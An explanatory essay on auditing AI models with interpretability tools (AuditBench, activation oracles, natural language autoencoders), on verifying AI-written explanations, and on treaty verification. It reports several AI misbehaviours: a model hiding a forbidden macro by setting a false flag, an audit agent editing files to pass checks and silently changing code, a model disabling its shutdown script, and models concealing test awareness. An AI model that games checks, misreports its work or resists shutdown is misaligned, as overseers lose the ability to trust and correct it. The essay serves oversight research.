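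Games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer cannot play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version that can run thousands of times. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations on AI safety. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by either a milder or a stronger method, giving four models per behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, played 16 games against each model with each set of tools. In each game it questioned the model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

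With nothing but ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tools were black-box. In one, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual chat format. This raised success to 58.0 percent. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. The white-box tools did much worse, and how much they helped depended on how the target had learned to hide its behaviour:

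| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success with five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The four changes average almost exactly zero, but one bad tool lowers the figure. It pushed models towards honesty, which led many of them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Without it, the other four tools would have added about 3 points overall.

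In some cases white-box tools made a large difference. Conversation alone found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an oracle that answers questions about activations. But two black-box tools reached 15. In other cases the tools found evidence that the investigator did not understand. One model secretly wrote code that passed tests by memorising the answers. The sparse autoencoder picked up features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

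Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool that works on one kind of target may fail on another, and nobody knows which kind future models will resemble. They also concede that their models' hidden behaviours come from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than an aim that develops gradually. AuditBench also favours black-box tools, because every one of its models displays its behaviour in the right situation, whereas a schemer waiting for a real opportunity might display nothing. The benchmark is good evidence that white-box tools add little to today's best questioning techniques on models like these, but much weaker evidence about models that behave perfectly whenever they are under observation.

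### Tools that turn activations into text

The oracle that did well in AuditBench is one of a newer family of tools that describe a model's activations in words. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained further to take an activation as input and answer questions about it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. They put the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

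A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents Anthropic's version, which has two parts that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only the description and guesses the activation, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, so omitting something important from the description lowers the reward. The trained autoencoders captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations.

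Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

The tool's descriptions also contain falsehoods. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting claims that recur across neighbouring words. Longer training does not solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made the descriptions better at predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details, though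 a modified training signal curbed this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training can make the tools worse at some auditing tasks. Oracles have similar faults. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness, and warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that.

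In their experiment most relevant to successors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to Marks's reward-pleasing model. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the invented documents, and gave them to an AI auditor. With the natural language autoencoder, the auditor could identify the hidden aim without access to any training data. The sparse autoencoder did not help, probably because it learns only from the activations it sees, whereas the natural language autoencoder's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target and so has already learned about the fictional Oxford study. The natural language autoencoder helped the auditor explain why the model had its odd habits, though not find more of them. Black-box tools are worst at giving this kind of explanation.

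A new model may not need its own interpretability tool if it belongs to the same family as an earlier one. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained each oracle on one base model and used it unchanged on versions of that model with further training. Training a new oracle also takes little compute, at 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. Across families, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) kept a single natural language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B and trained small adapters to translate other models' activations into a form it could read. A classifier trained on descriptions of Qwen's own activations scored 95.3 percent on Qwen, 88.2 to 94.4 percent on models used to build the adapter system, and 84.9 percent on OLMo, which was not used to build it.

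Sharing one tool in this way gives up the advantage that mattered in the audit of Marks's model. Qwen's verbaliser can describe another model's activations only with concepts that Qwen has, so an auditor who used Agent N's tool on Agent N+1 would get a fluent account of what is familiar and perhaps nothing about what is new. But a tool made from the new model may also be unreliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts in oracles trained on models with extra training, and it is unclear whether anyone should trust a suspect model's copy to describe it. It would be sensible to use both tools and compare their accounts, since training one takes little work compared with training the model.

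Researchers would have to rediscover some knowledge for each new system. In Marks's model, an autoencoder reading a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the reward-model aim, but one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and a successor with a different design might hold the same information somewhere else.

### Successive audits at one company

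Anthropic's system cards show the same methods in use on one model after another. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic lists activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs among its practical tools. An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. In one test, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which relies on a different method, supported this, indicating that the earlier answer had outweighed the calculator's.

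The Opus 4.6 system card also shows why auditors want to examine a model's internals. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the model mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, and its admission that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for such unstated suspicion by reading 50 randomly chosen points in each of the model's responses and flagging the response if the description of any point referred to a test. This flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4 percent on ordinary coding sessions. On 7 of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. These figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how often the model thinks it is in a test. On one evaluation, the method found less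 suspicion than the model had openly stated.

During the audit of the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for one task prohibited macros. The model used one and set a variable indicating that it had not. This did not appear in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader.

By April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, white-box checks had become a routine part of Anthropic's system cards. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of being tested, as it had with Sonnet 4.5, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model.

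The method used in that experiment carried over to several generations of models. Researchers wrote a pair of contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and suppressed the resulting direction. They had to recalculate the direction for every model, but the procedure stayed roughly the same, so they could see a trend from one generation to the next. Simple methods have the strongest record of carrying over, but that record comes from one company over less than a year, on models that work broadly alike.

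### Standards of proof

Standards of evidence ought to carry over best, because they do not depend on how any particular network works. Syed's study of misalignment directions showed that an effect proves nothing about a particular direction if random directions also produce it, and the same should be true in any successor. Likewise, auditors should not know the answer before they start, and a claim about a model's internals is stronger when a second, different method supports it.

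Researchers have also begun to work out standards for claims that nobody can check directly, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should raise or lower a model's suspicion and watched whether their measure followed. They compared tests with real use, pushed the activations towards or away from test awareness, and rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. The measure moved as expected each time, or at least never clearly the other way. This is reasonable evidence, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such checks do not show that the tool has read off a belief about being tested. A description could pass all three checks by following cues in the text that make a situation look like a test, without describing anything the model concluded from them.

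One model passing a standard doesn't settle anything about the next model, and the standard itself may need repair. Successors also learn about the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their AI auditor partly because it had no knowledge of the paper describing Marks's game. Any later model, whether player or target, may have knowledge of that paper and every other published method. Understanding why a test worked remains valuable after the test fails, because it lets people design a replacement.

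### If successors stop writing down their reasoning

*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that monitors of written reasoning already miss anything the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimates how far the model recognises tests. Thezvi expects future Claude models to spot tests better and mention them less. A successor might go further and do long stretches of reasoning entirely in its activations.

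Some black-box tools would still work. The most successful ones in AuditBench draw out revealing outputs and don't need the model to explain itself. But an auditor could no longer read a model's reasons and then check them, as Google DeepMind's team did when Gemini disabled its shutdown script.

Several white-box methods would also be less effective. Anthropic found some of Sonnet 4.5's suspicion features by looking at which features were active when the model wrote that it was in a test. Crosscoders pair activations at matching words, so a reasoning step that produced no word in Agent N+1 would have no counterpart in Agent N. Natural language autoencoders first learn to summarise the text leading up to each activation, and a wordless step would have no such text. Contrasting prompts would still work, since they need only inputs.

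White-box evidence would then matter most when the tools for collecting it were hardest to check. Researchers could now compare activation-reading tools with models' written reasoning to find out which tools agree with the text when it is honest and which detect when it isn't. The results would help them judge a successor that doesn't reason in words, and they couldn't gather those results later unless they still had older models to study.

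## Can people check what AI systems say about the insides of other AI systems?

Any tool that could describe the reasoning a later AI system doesn't write down would itself be an AI system, and AI systems already write more descriptions of other models' insides than people can. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Such descriptions help people only if they are easier to check than to write, and if few wrong ones pass the check.

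### Checking against producing

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which may take many attempts to solve, though anyone can check a finished grid at a glance. Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* applies the idea to AI oversight. People reviewing a large body of code will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can check it far more easily than they could have found it.

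Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagree about how far this principle extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check, so almost anything can be delegated. Christiano's own summary is narrower, saying only that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth says that if he adopted the broader assumption, his views on AI would mostly match Christiano's.

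People who doubt that answers are easier to check than to find argue that this intuition comes from puzzles whose answers happen to be easy to check. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A customer who orders software can see that it runs, but showing that it has no security holes may take as much work as writing it.

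Defenders reply that a customer can refuse any program that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler one. They also argue that hidden flaws in a refrigerator are a reason to build one at home only if building a better one is easier than spotting the flaws.

The refrigerator reply doesn't help much with AI systems, because people who distrust an explanation of Agent N+1 can delay deployment instead of writing a better one. They need to know whether their checks are good enough, however hard the explanation was to produce. The other reply is more useful. Reviewers can insist on explanations in a form that is easy to check, such as the compact proofs that Gross and colleagues built for tiny transformers, and reject the rest. But nobody knows how to write such proofs for large models, so for now reviewers who followed this rule would reject nearly every explanation of the systems that matter.

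The difficulty of checking also depends on the claim. Checking that no part of a network detects when the network is being tested is much harder than checking that one attention head copies names, just as showing that software has no security holes is harder than showing that it runs.

### What a high score can hide

The 2023 project shows how a check can go wrong. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to score them:

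1. GPT-4 read passages marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short description, such as "days of the week".
2. Given only the description, GPT-4 guessed how active the neuron would be on each word of some passages.
3. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. It also warned that a neuron might respond to many unrelated things, or to a concept people have no word for.

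Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the explanations that scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences that fitted each explanation and searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64 percent of the inputs that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the inputs that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to a sentence about Thursday. Among these top explanations, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a more accurate explanation.

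The scoring method missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about 2001, but this lowers the score only if a random passage mentions 2001. If one passage in 1,000 does, none of the five will mention it about 99.5 percent of the time, and the explanation will get a perfect score.

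Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the information its neurons supposedly represented. For a neuron said to represent years, a researcher can give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the model relies on that neuron for the year, its answer should change to match. Huang and colleagues found little or no such effect. Part of the problem may be that superposition spreads concepts across many neurons, so single neurons are the wrong things to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explained features instead and introduced five new scoring methods, one of which scores an explanation by intervening on the feature.

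Intervention tests can also mislead, as the dormant pathways and backup heads in earlier experiments showed. But testing an explanation on cases where it should hold is an easy improvement that requires no new theory. Someone who knows how neurons tend to respond can also test the explanation on the cases where it is most likely to fail.

### Checking against answers people already have

Researchers can also test an AI explainer on a network that people have already studied. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of circuits from six published analyses. The agent had to work out what each component did by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which took about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

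The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one pass. One reason may be that the model already knew some of the answers. One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without running any experiments, it listed the attention heads and their functions, though it hadn't mentioned recognising the task while analysing it. On another task, it guessed something close to the published algorithm.

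To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled versions. Accuracy on the Mary and John task barely fell until scrambled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence at least partly. It may have tolerated moderate noise because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

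The published answers were not always right either. A study of Pythia-160M, a small open model, had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most strongly to that token only 42 percent of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have scored lower for disagreeing with the published answer.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require a human answer for comparison. If an AI system claims that two heads do the same job, researchers can swap the relevant weights between them and measure how much the model's predictions change. On a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), groups defined by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the AI agent's groups close to zero on average. The swap test is much harder to pass from memory. But it tests only whether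 the heads are interchangeable, so two interchangeable heads with the same wrong description would pass.

Answers that a model could not have seen in training would make better tests. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people completed after the model's training data ends. Such research will become scarcer if AI systems take over most interpretability work, because the new answers will come from the systems being tested. This is a reason for people to keep doing some of this research after transformative AI arrives, even if they are much slower than AI systems.

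### Rerunning the experiments

Reviewers usually judge a paper by reading it, but an AI system can write a convincing paper about an experiment that failed. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents based on Claude Code that examine the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the text. It checks three things:

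- **Coherence:** whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree with one another.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a rerun gives the same results. The agent that repeats the experiment cannot see the original report, so it can't copy the numbers.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for another model or for new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

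Bai and colleagues ran reproducibility and coherence checks on 30 projects. AI agents did 20 of them, half repeating published studies and half investigating open questions. People wrote the other ten. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one coherence check.

Some of the problems would be hard to find by reading alone. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The rerun on all the data gave 0.72. Another agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" its account of the Mary and John circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. In a third project, disabling the supposed circuit did less damage than disabling random parts of the network.

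Papers can also report experiments that are missing from their code. In the clearest case, a paper from a human-written project on removing knowledge from language models reported a probe analysis and tests against adversarial attacks, but MechEvalAgent found no code for either. The researchers may still have run these experiments, but outsiders could not repeat them.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers identified, and 51 that they missed. If every reported failure is real, the agent found 118 of the 138 known failures and the reviewers found 87. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it ran three times on each project and a failure found in any run counted, while only one person reviewed each project. The reviewers were also among the paper's authors, and some disagreements were about how to read the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts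 as redundant.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both sides missed. If the agent and the people found failures independently, there would be about 87 × 118 / 67, or 153, failures in total, and both sides would have missed about 15. If they tend to miss the same failures, they missed more than that, but these figures are not enough to estimate how many more.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers much less often when it couldn't run the code. The full system agreed over 80 percent of the time, while a version that read only the report and another that could read the code but not run it agreed about 45 percent of the time on average. The full system was also faster than people, who took 2.2 hours on average. It usually took under half an hour on AI-generated projects and about an hour on human-written ones.

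But MechEvalAgent's own work needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. When told to rerun the exact code, it sometimes changed the code without saying so. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly prevented this. People also noticed problems that MechEvalAgent missed, such as a figure for a neuron's overall importance that came from only one of several tasks.

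A successful rerun shows that an experiment gave the reported result, but not that it was the right experiment to run. If an AI researcher tests a deception detector only on models that write down their deceptive plans, every rerun will reproduce its success on those models, even if the detector would miss deception in models that don't write down their plans.

### When several explanations pass

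Explanations that contradict one another may all pass even a careful set of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X that is 0 or 1, and two internal parts, A and B, each copy it. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1.

One explanation is that the network works through A alone, and another is that it works through B alone. The output is still correct when either one is set to 0 and the other is kept. Even a reviewer who prefers the smallest working circuit cannot choose between the two explanations.

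Testing one part at a time solves the problem. Suppose X is 1 and a tester sets only A to 0. The explanation that names only A predicts an output of 0, but the real output is 1 because B still works. Setting only B to 0 refutes the explanation that names only B in the same way. The explanation that either part is enough correctly predicts both results.

Real networks are harder to interpret. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each of these circuits could be interpreted as 535.8 combinations of logical steps on average, or 45,543 in total.

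They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. To test a match, they changed the internal values and checked that the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different places. Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network does have a unique underlying explanation. They say an explanation should match the network's internal steps at every layer, because two explanations can match its outputs and still describe different algorithms. This standard is sensible, but Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even with tests that changed internal values. Those tests checked only the parts of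 the network to which an algorithm had been assigned, so requiring an explanation to account for every internal state might rule out many of the rivals. That requirement would bring reviewers closer to the near-complete account that ambitious interpretability seeks.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two explanations both let people predict and control a model, people can use either. For a safety assessment, that is true only in situations where the explanations agree. For example, one explanation might imply that a model stays honest when no one is observing it and another might not, but tests under observation could confirm both.

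The problem also appears in a real language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used a standard software library to search GPT-2 small for the Mary and John circuit. He varied seven research choices, including how to disable parts of the network and how to measure performance, using only options from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. He turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour happens and how many of its components take part. A company might file this kind of statement under European AI law.

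Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 percent of cases) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5 percent) placed it mainly in the late layers. Using the same performance measure throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, the circuits disagreed 27.1 percent of the time, while random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2 percent of the time. The search was therefore finding real structure, but not reliably enough for an audit. The result comes from one researcher's preprint on one small model and one task, and he has not yet run a planned test on a second model.

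Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a claim should list the reasonable choices, run all of them, and report what share support it. This would be tedious for people but easy for AI systems. It would also let a reviewer reject a claim without deciding which choices were correct. But a false claim could still pass if every choice on the list shared the same mistake.

### What gets through the checks

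An invented example shows how much a check's error rate matters. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 explanations, and 50 are wrong. A check catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 2 percent of the sound ones. It accepts 10 wrong explanations and 931 sound ones, so about 1.1 percent of the accepted explanations are wrong.

That result is less good than it looks, because a safety claim may need many explanations to be right at once. If a claim needs 100 accepted explanations and errors are independent, the probability that it holds is 0.989^100, or about 34 percent using the unrounded figure. To raise this to 95 percent, a single check would have to catch about 99 percent of the wrong explanations.

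| Checks | Share of accepted explanations that are wrong | Chance that all 100 are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% |
| One check | 1.1% | 34% |
| Two checks that miss errors independently | 0.2% | 80% |
| Two checks that miss the same errors | 1.1% | 34% |
| One check that cannot see 20 of the 50 errors | 2.7% | 6% |

The last two rows show that a second check helps a great deal if it misses different errors from the first, but not at all if it misses the same ones. In the bottom row, the checker shares a mistaken assumption with the explainer, so it misses all 20 of the errors that follow from that assumption. This could easily happen if both are copies of one model. MechEvalAgent ran on Claude Code, and Bai and colleagues suggest combining different models in future.

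Explanations can also share errors. If wrong explanations come in clusters, a claim that needs all 100 to be right has a better chance than the table suggests, because most sets of 100 may avoid the clusters. In the extreme case where all 100 are right or wrong together, the claim would hold about 99 percent of the time. Shared errors make a conclusion less reliable when several explanations each support it, like the ten papers in Bowkis and colleagues' example, because a single mistake can undermine all of them. Reviewers therefore need to know how the errors are related, as well as how many there are.

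In practice, reviewers would have to measure the 80 percent figure, and one way is to use planted errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team caught 40 out of 50 mistakes, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. In the example above, the chance that the safety claim holds would then be between about 17 and 55 percent.

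Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, and the same may be true of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. Planting a behaviour doesn't settle which explanation of it is correct. Méloux and colleagues had trained their network to compute a known function, but they still found thousands of explanations of how it did so. A deliberately deceptive explaining system could put its errors where it expected the check to fail, so a rate measured on honest mistakes would not apply to it.

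### Errors that reviewers do not notice

Human research contains undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that errors in automated alignment research will be harder to find. They give five reasons, and human knowledge of how networks work would help address some much more than others.

When AI systems do research, training rewards them for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Mechanistic knowledge helps reviewers catch these errors when they can turn it into an experiment, because disabling an attention head has the same effect however persuasive the report about it was. It helps less with choosing which experiment to run. If reviewers always run the same tests, training may favour explanations that pass those tests even if they are wrong.

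AI systems that do research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being examined work out that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information could leak in ways that a reviewer would never check. Mechanistic knowledge could help a lot here. A reviewer could look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without having to guess which clue revealed the test.

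Agents from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. People who have learned about networks through their own experiments can question an assumption that all the agents share. New researchers would be less able to do this if they learned the subject mainly from AI-written papers.

The volume of research is a fourth problem, and knowing more does little to help people read faster. Anthropic already relied on a monitor to check its automated alignment researchers for cheating. An AI agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would have to trust its choice. An experienced researcher could choose instead, though only from the papers they had time to look at. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new results. They would score these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save people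 time, but the results could score well even if the original conclusions were wrong.

AI systems may use arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments depend on unfamiliar concepts. Reviewers could still test predictions about a network that follow from such an argument. But they would struggle to tell which predictions matter most, or whether the tests cover the situations where the network could do harm. What people know about the network's mechanisms is least useful in this case, unless they can learn the new concepts.

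Bowkis and colleagues think these errors are especially dangerous because alignment research lacks a safe way to learn from mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory corrected them. An overconfident safety assessment, by contrast, could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

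People can check some claims about a network's mechanisms by experiment. Researchers can disable parts of a stored copy of the network, compare the result with the prediction, and try again without deploying anything. This makes a claim that a certain circuit copies names much easier to correct than a claim that the next AI system is not scheming. Using findings about circuits to conclude that a system is not scheming still requires judgement about which mechanisms matter and whether anyone has overlooked one. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success, and expect human judgement on the hardest of them to be systematically flawed.

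Mechanistic knowledge might still help with these judgements indirectly. One way to get reliable work on fuzzy tasks is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and hope that the agents do equally well on the fuzzy ones. People can't confirm this by grading the fuzzy work, so they need another way to predict it. Bowkis and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability among the research that could help, because people who know what an agent learned from the checkable tasks might be able to tell whether it will apply that to the fuzzy ones.

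## Could inspecting a model's internals help verify a treaty?

A researcher can test a claim about a network's mechanisms on a stored copy, but a rival government usually has no copy, because the weights are among the owner's most valuable secrets. It may also distrust the people who made the claim, their tools and their computers. Interpretability can help verify a treaty only if inspectors overcome these obstacles, and only if they learn something from it that they couldn't learn from evidence that is easier to get.

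### Who has proposed it

Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments for the field. The fifth is that people who can interpret each other's AI systems will find it much easier to trust one another and coordinate. A developer who knows that a rival examines its own models closely has less reason to fear a reckless release, and so less reason to race. A small discussion group rated this argument lowest, just below the idea that auditing tools would let regulators write better rules, though Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

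The group's fourth argument was that researchers could search models for real examples of the problems they fear. Nanda hoped that finding a deceptive model that seemed aligned would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. Similarly, Amodei later hoped that interpretability would supply compelling evidence of danger. Such evidence might persuade governments to sign an agreement, but it would not show whether they were keeping it.

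*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes closest to a developed case. It examines 21 laws, agreements and voluntary frameworks on AI, and compares the access to a model that each one's evidence assumes with the access independent evaluators actually have. Each of the seven main cases had at least one claim for which the two did not match. One of the seven is an international treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

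Seth and Sankarapu accept that ordinary tests can show that a model has a capability or put bounds on its bias. But like Amodei, they think good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a hidden objective. Developers already voluntarily give some outside evaluators access to models before release. Seth and Sankarapu want that access to cover probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training.

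They concede that interpretability is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own", and they propose a voluntary pilot, which is far less than a treaty would need. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise calls credibly showing that dangerous mechanisms are absent a "largely unsolved" problem, even for models with public weights. Treaty inspectors would face the same problem with less access.

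### What treaty proposals rely on

Most proposals for verifying AI treaties are about computers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Under their scheme, a state declares its large data centres and what it does with them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

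1. The declarations are accurate, so the state really trained or ran the models it says it did.
2. The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
3. The state makes no large undeclared use of its declared data centres.
4. The state has no hidden data centres.

Only the second could require anyone to look inside a model. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to cover all four: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

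Other proposals also focus on training and computing capacity rather than on models' internals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training and data centres, from satellite images and customs records to inspections of chip factories. Inspectors who visited a developer would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. None of the ten methods involves working out what a trained network computes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and stop research that advances towards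 superintelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime. Inspectors would have to stop states from acquiring capacity outside the regime, find any that already exists, and prevent capacity inside it from escaping, none of which requires examining a model's internals.

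There are good reasons to focus on tracking computation. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are physical objects, so states can control them more easily than data or algorithms, and that no AI system can run without computing hardware. Baker and colleagues add that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure, and that stored algorithms take up too little space to be tracked easily. Tracking computation is also useful whatever the rule is, because inspectors must know which models, data and code a state used before they can test them. Baker and colleagues leave the design of those tests to other researchers and acknowledge that existing ones are limited.

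Much of the equipment needed to verify a treaty does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often stand in for technical tools nobody has built. Such inspections can find hidden chips, but they cannot show whether a model has a hidden aim.

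The designers do leave room for white-box evidence. Harack and colleagues suggest that automated checks on a running model could cover its "detailed internal operations", for example to make sure it is not reasoning in forbidden ways. The intermediate results may be too large or too sensitive to store, so these checks would have to happen while the model runs. Probes take little enough compute for that. Seth and Sankarapu call their proposal "orthogonal" to Baker and colleagues' because theirs deals with the model, while Baker and colleagues' deals with the infrastructure that produces it.

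However, better white-box tools might not make a treaty harder to break. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would detect violations of the four conditions above with probabilities of 70, 50, 60 and 40 percent. A state that wants a forbidden model will build a hidden data centre and face a 40 percent risk of exposure. If better white-box tools raised the second probability from 50 to 95 percent, that risk would not change. The tools help only when the state cannot hide the violation elsewhere, as when the rule covers a model that it has to share with others.

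### Which limits depend on what is inside a model

| Possible limit | Main evidence of compliance | What internals could add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips or size of data centres | Chip registries, site inspections, satellite images, power use | Nothing |
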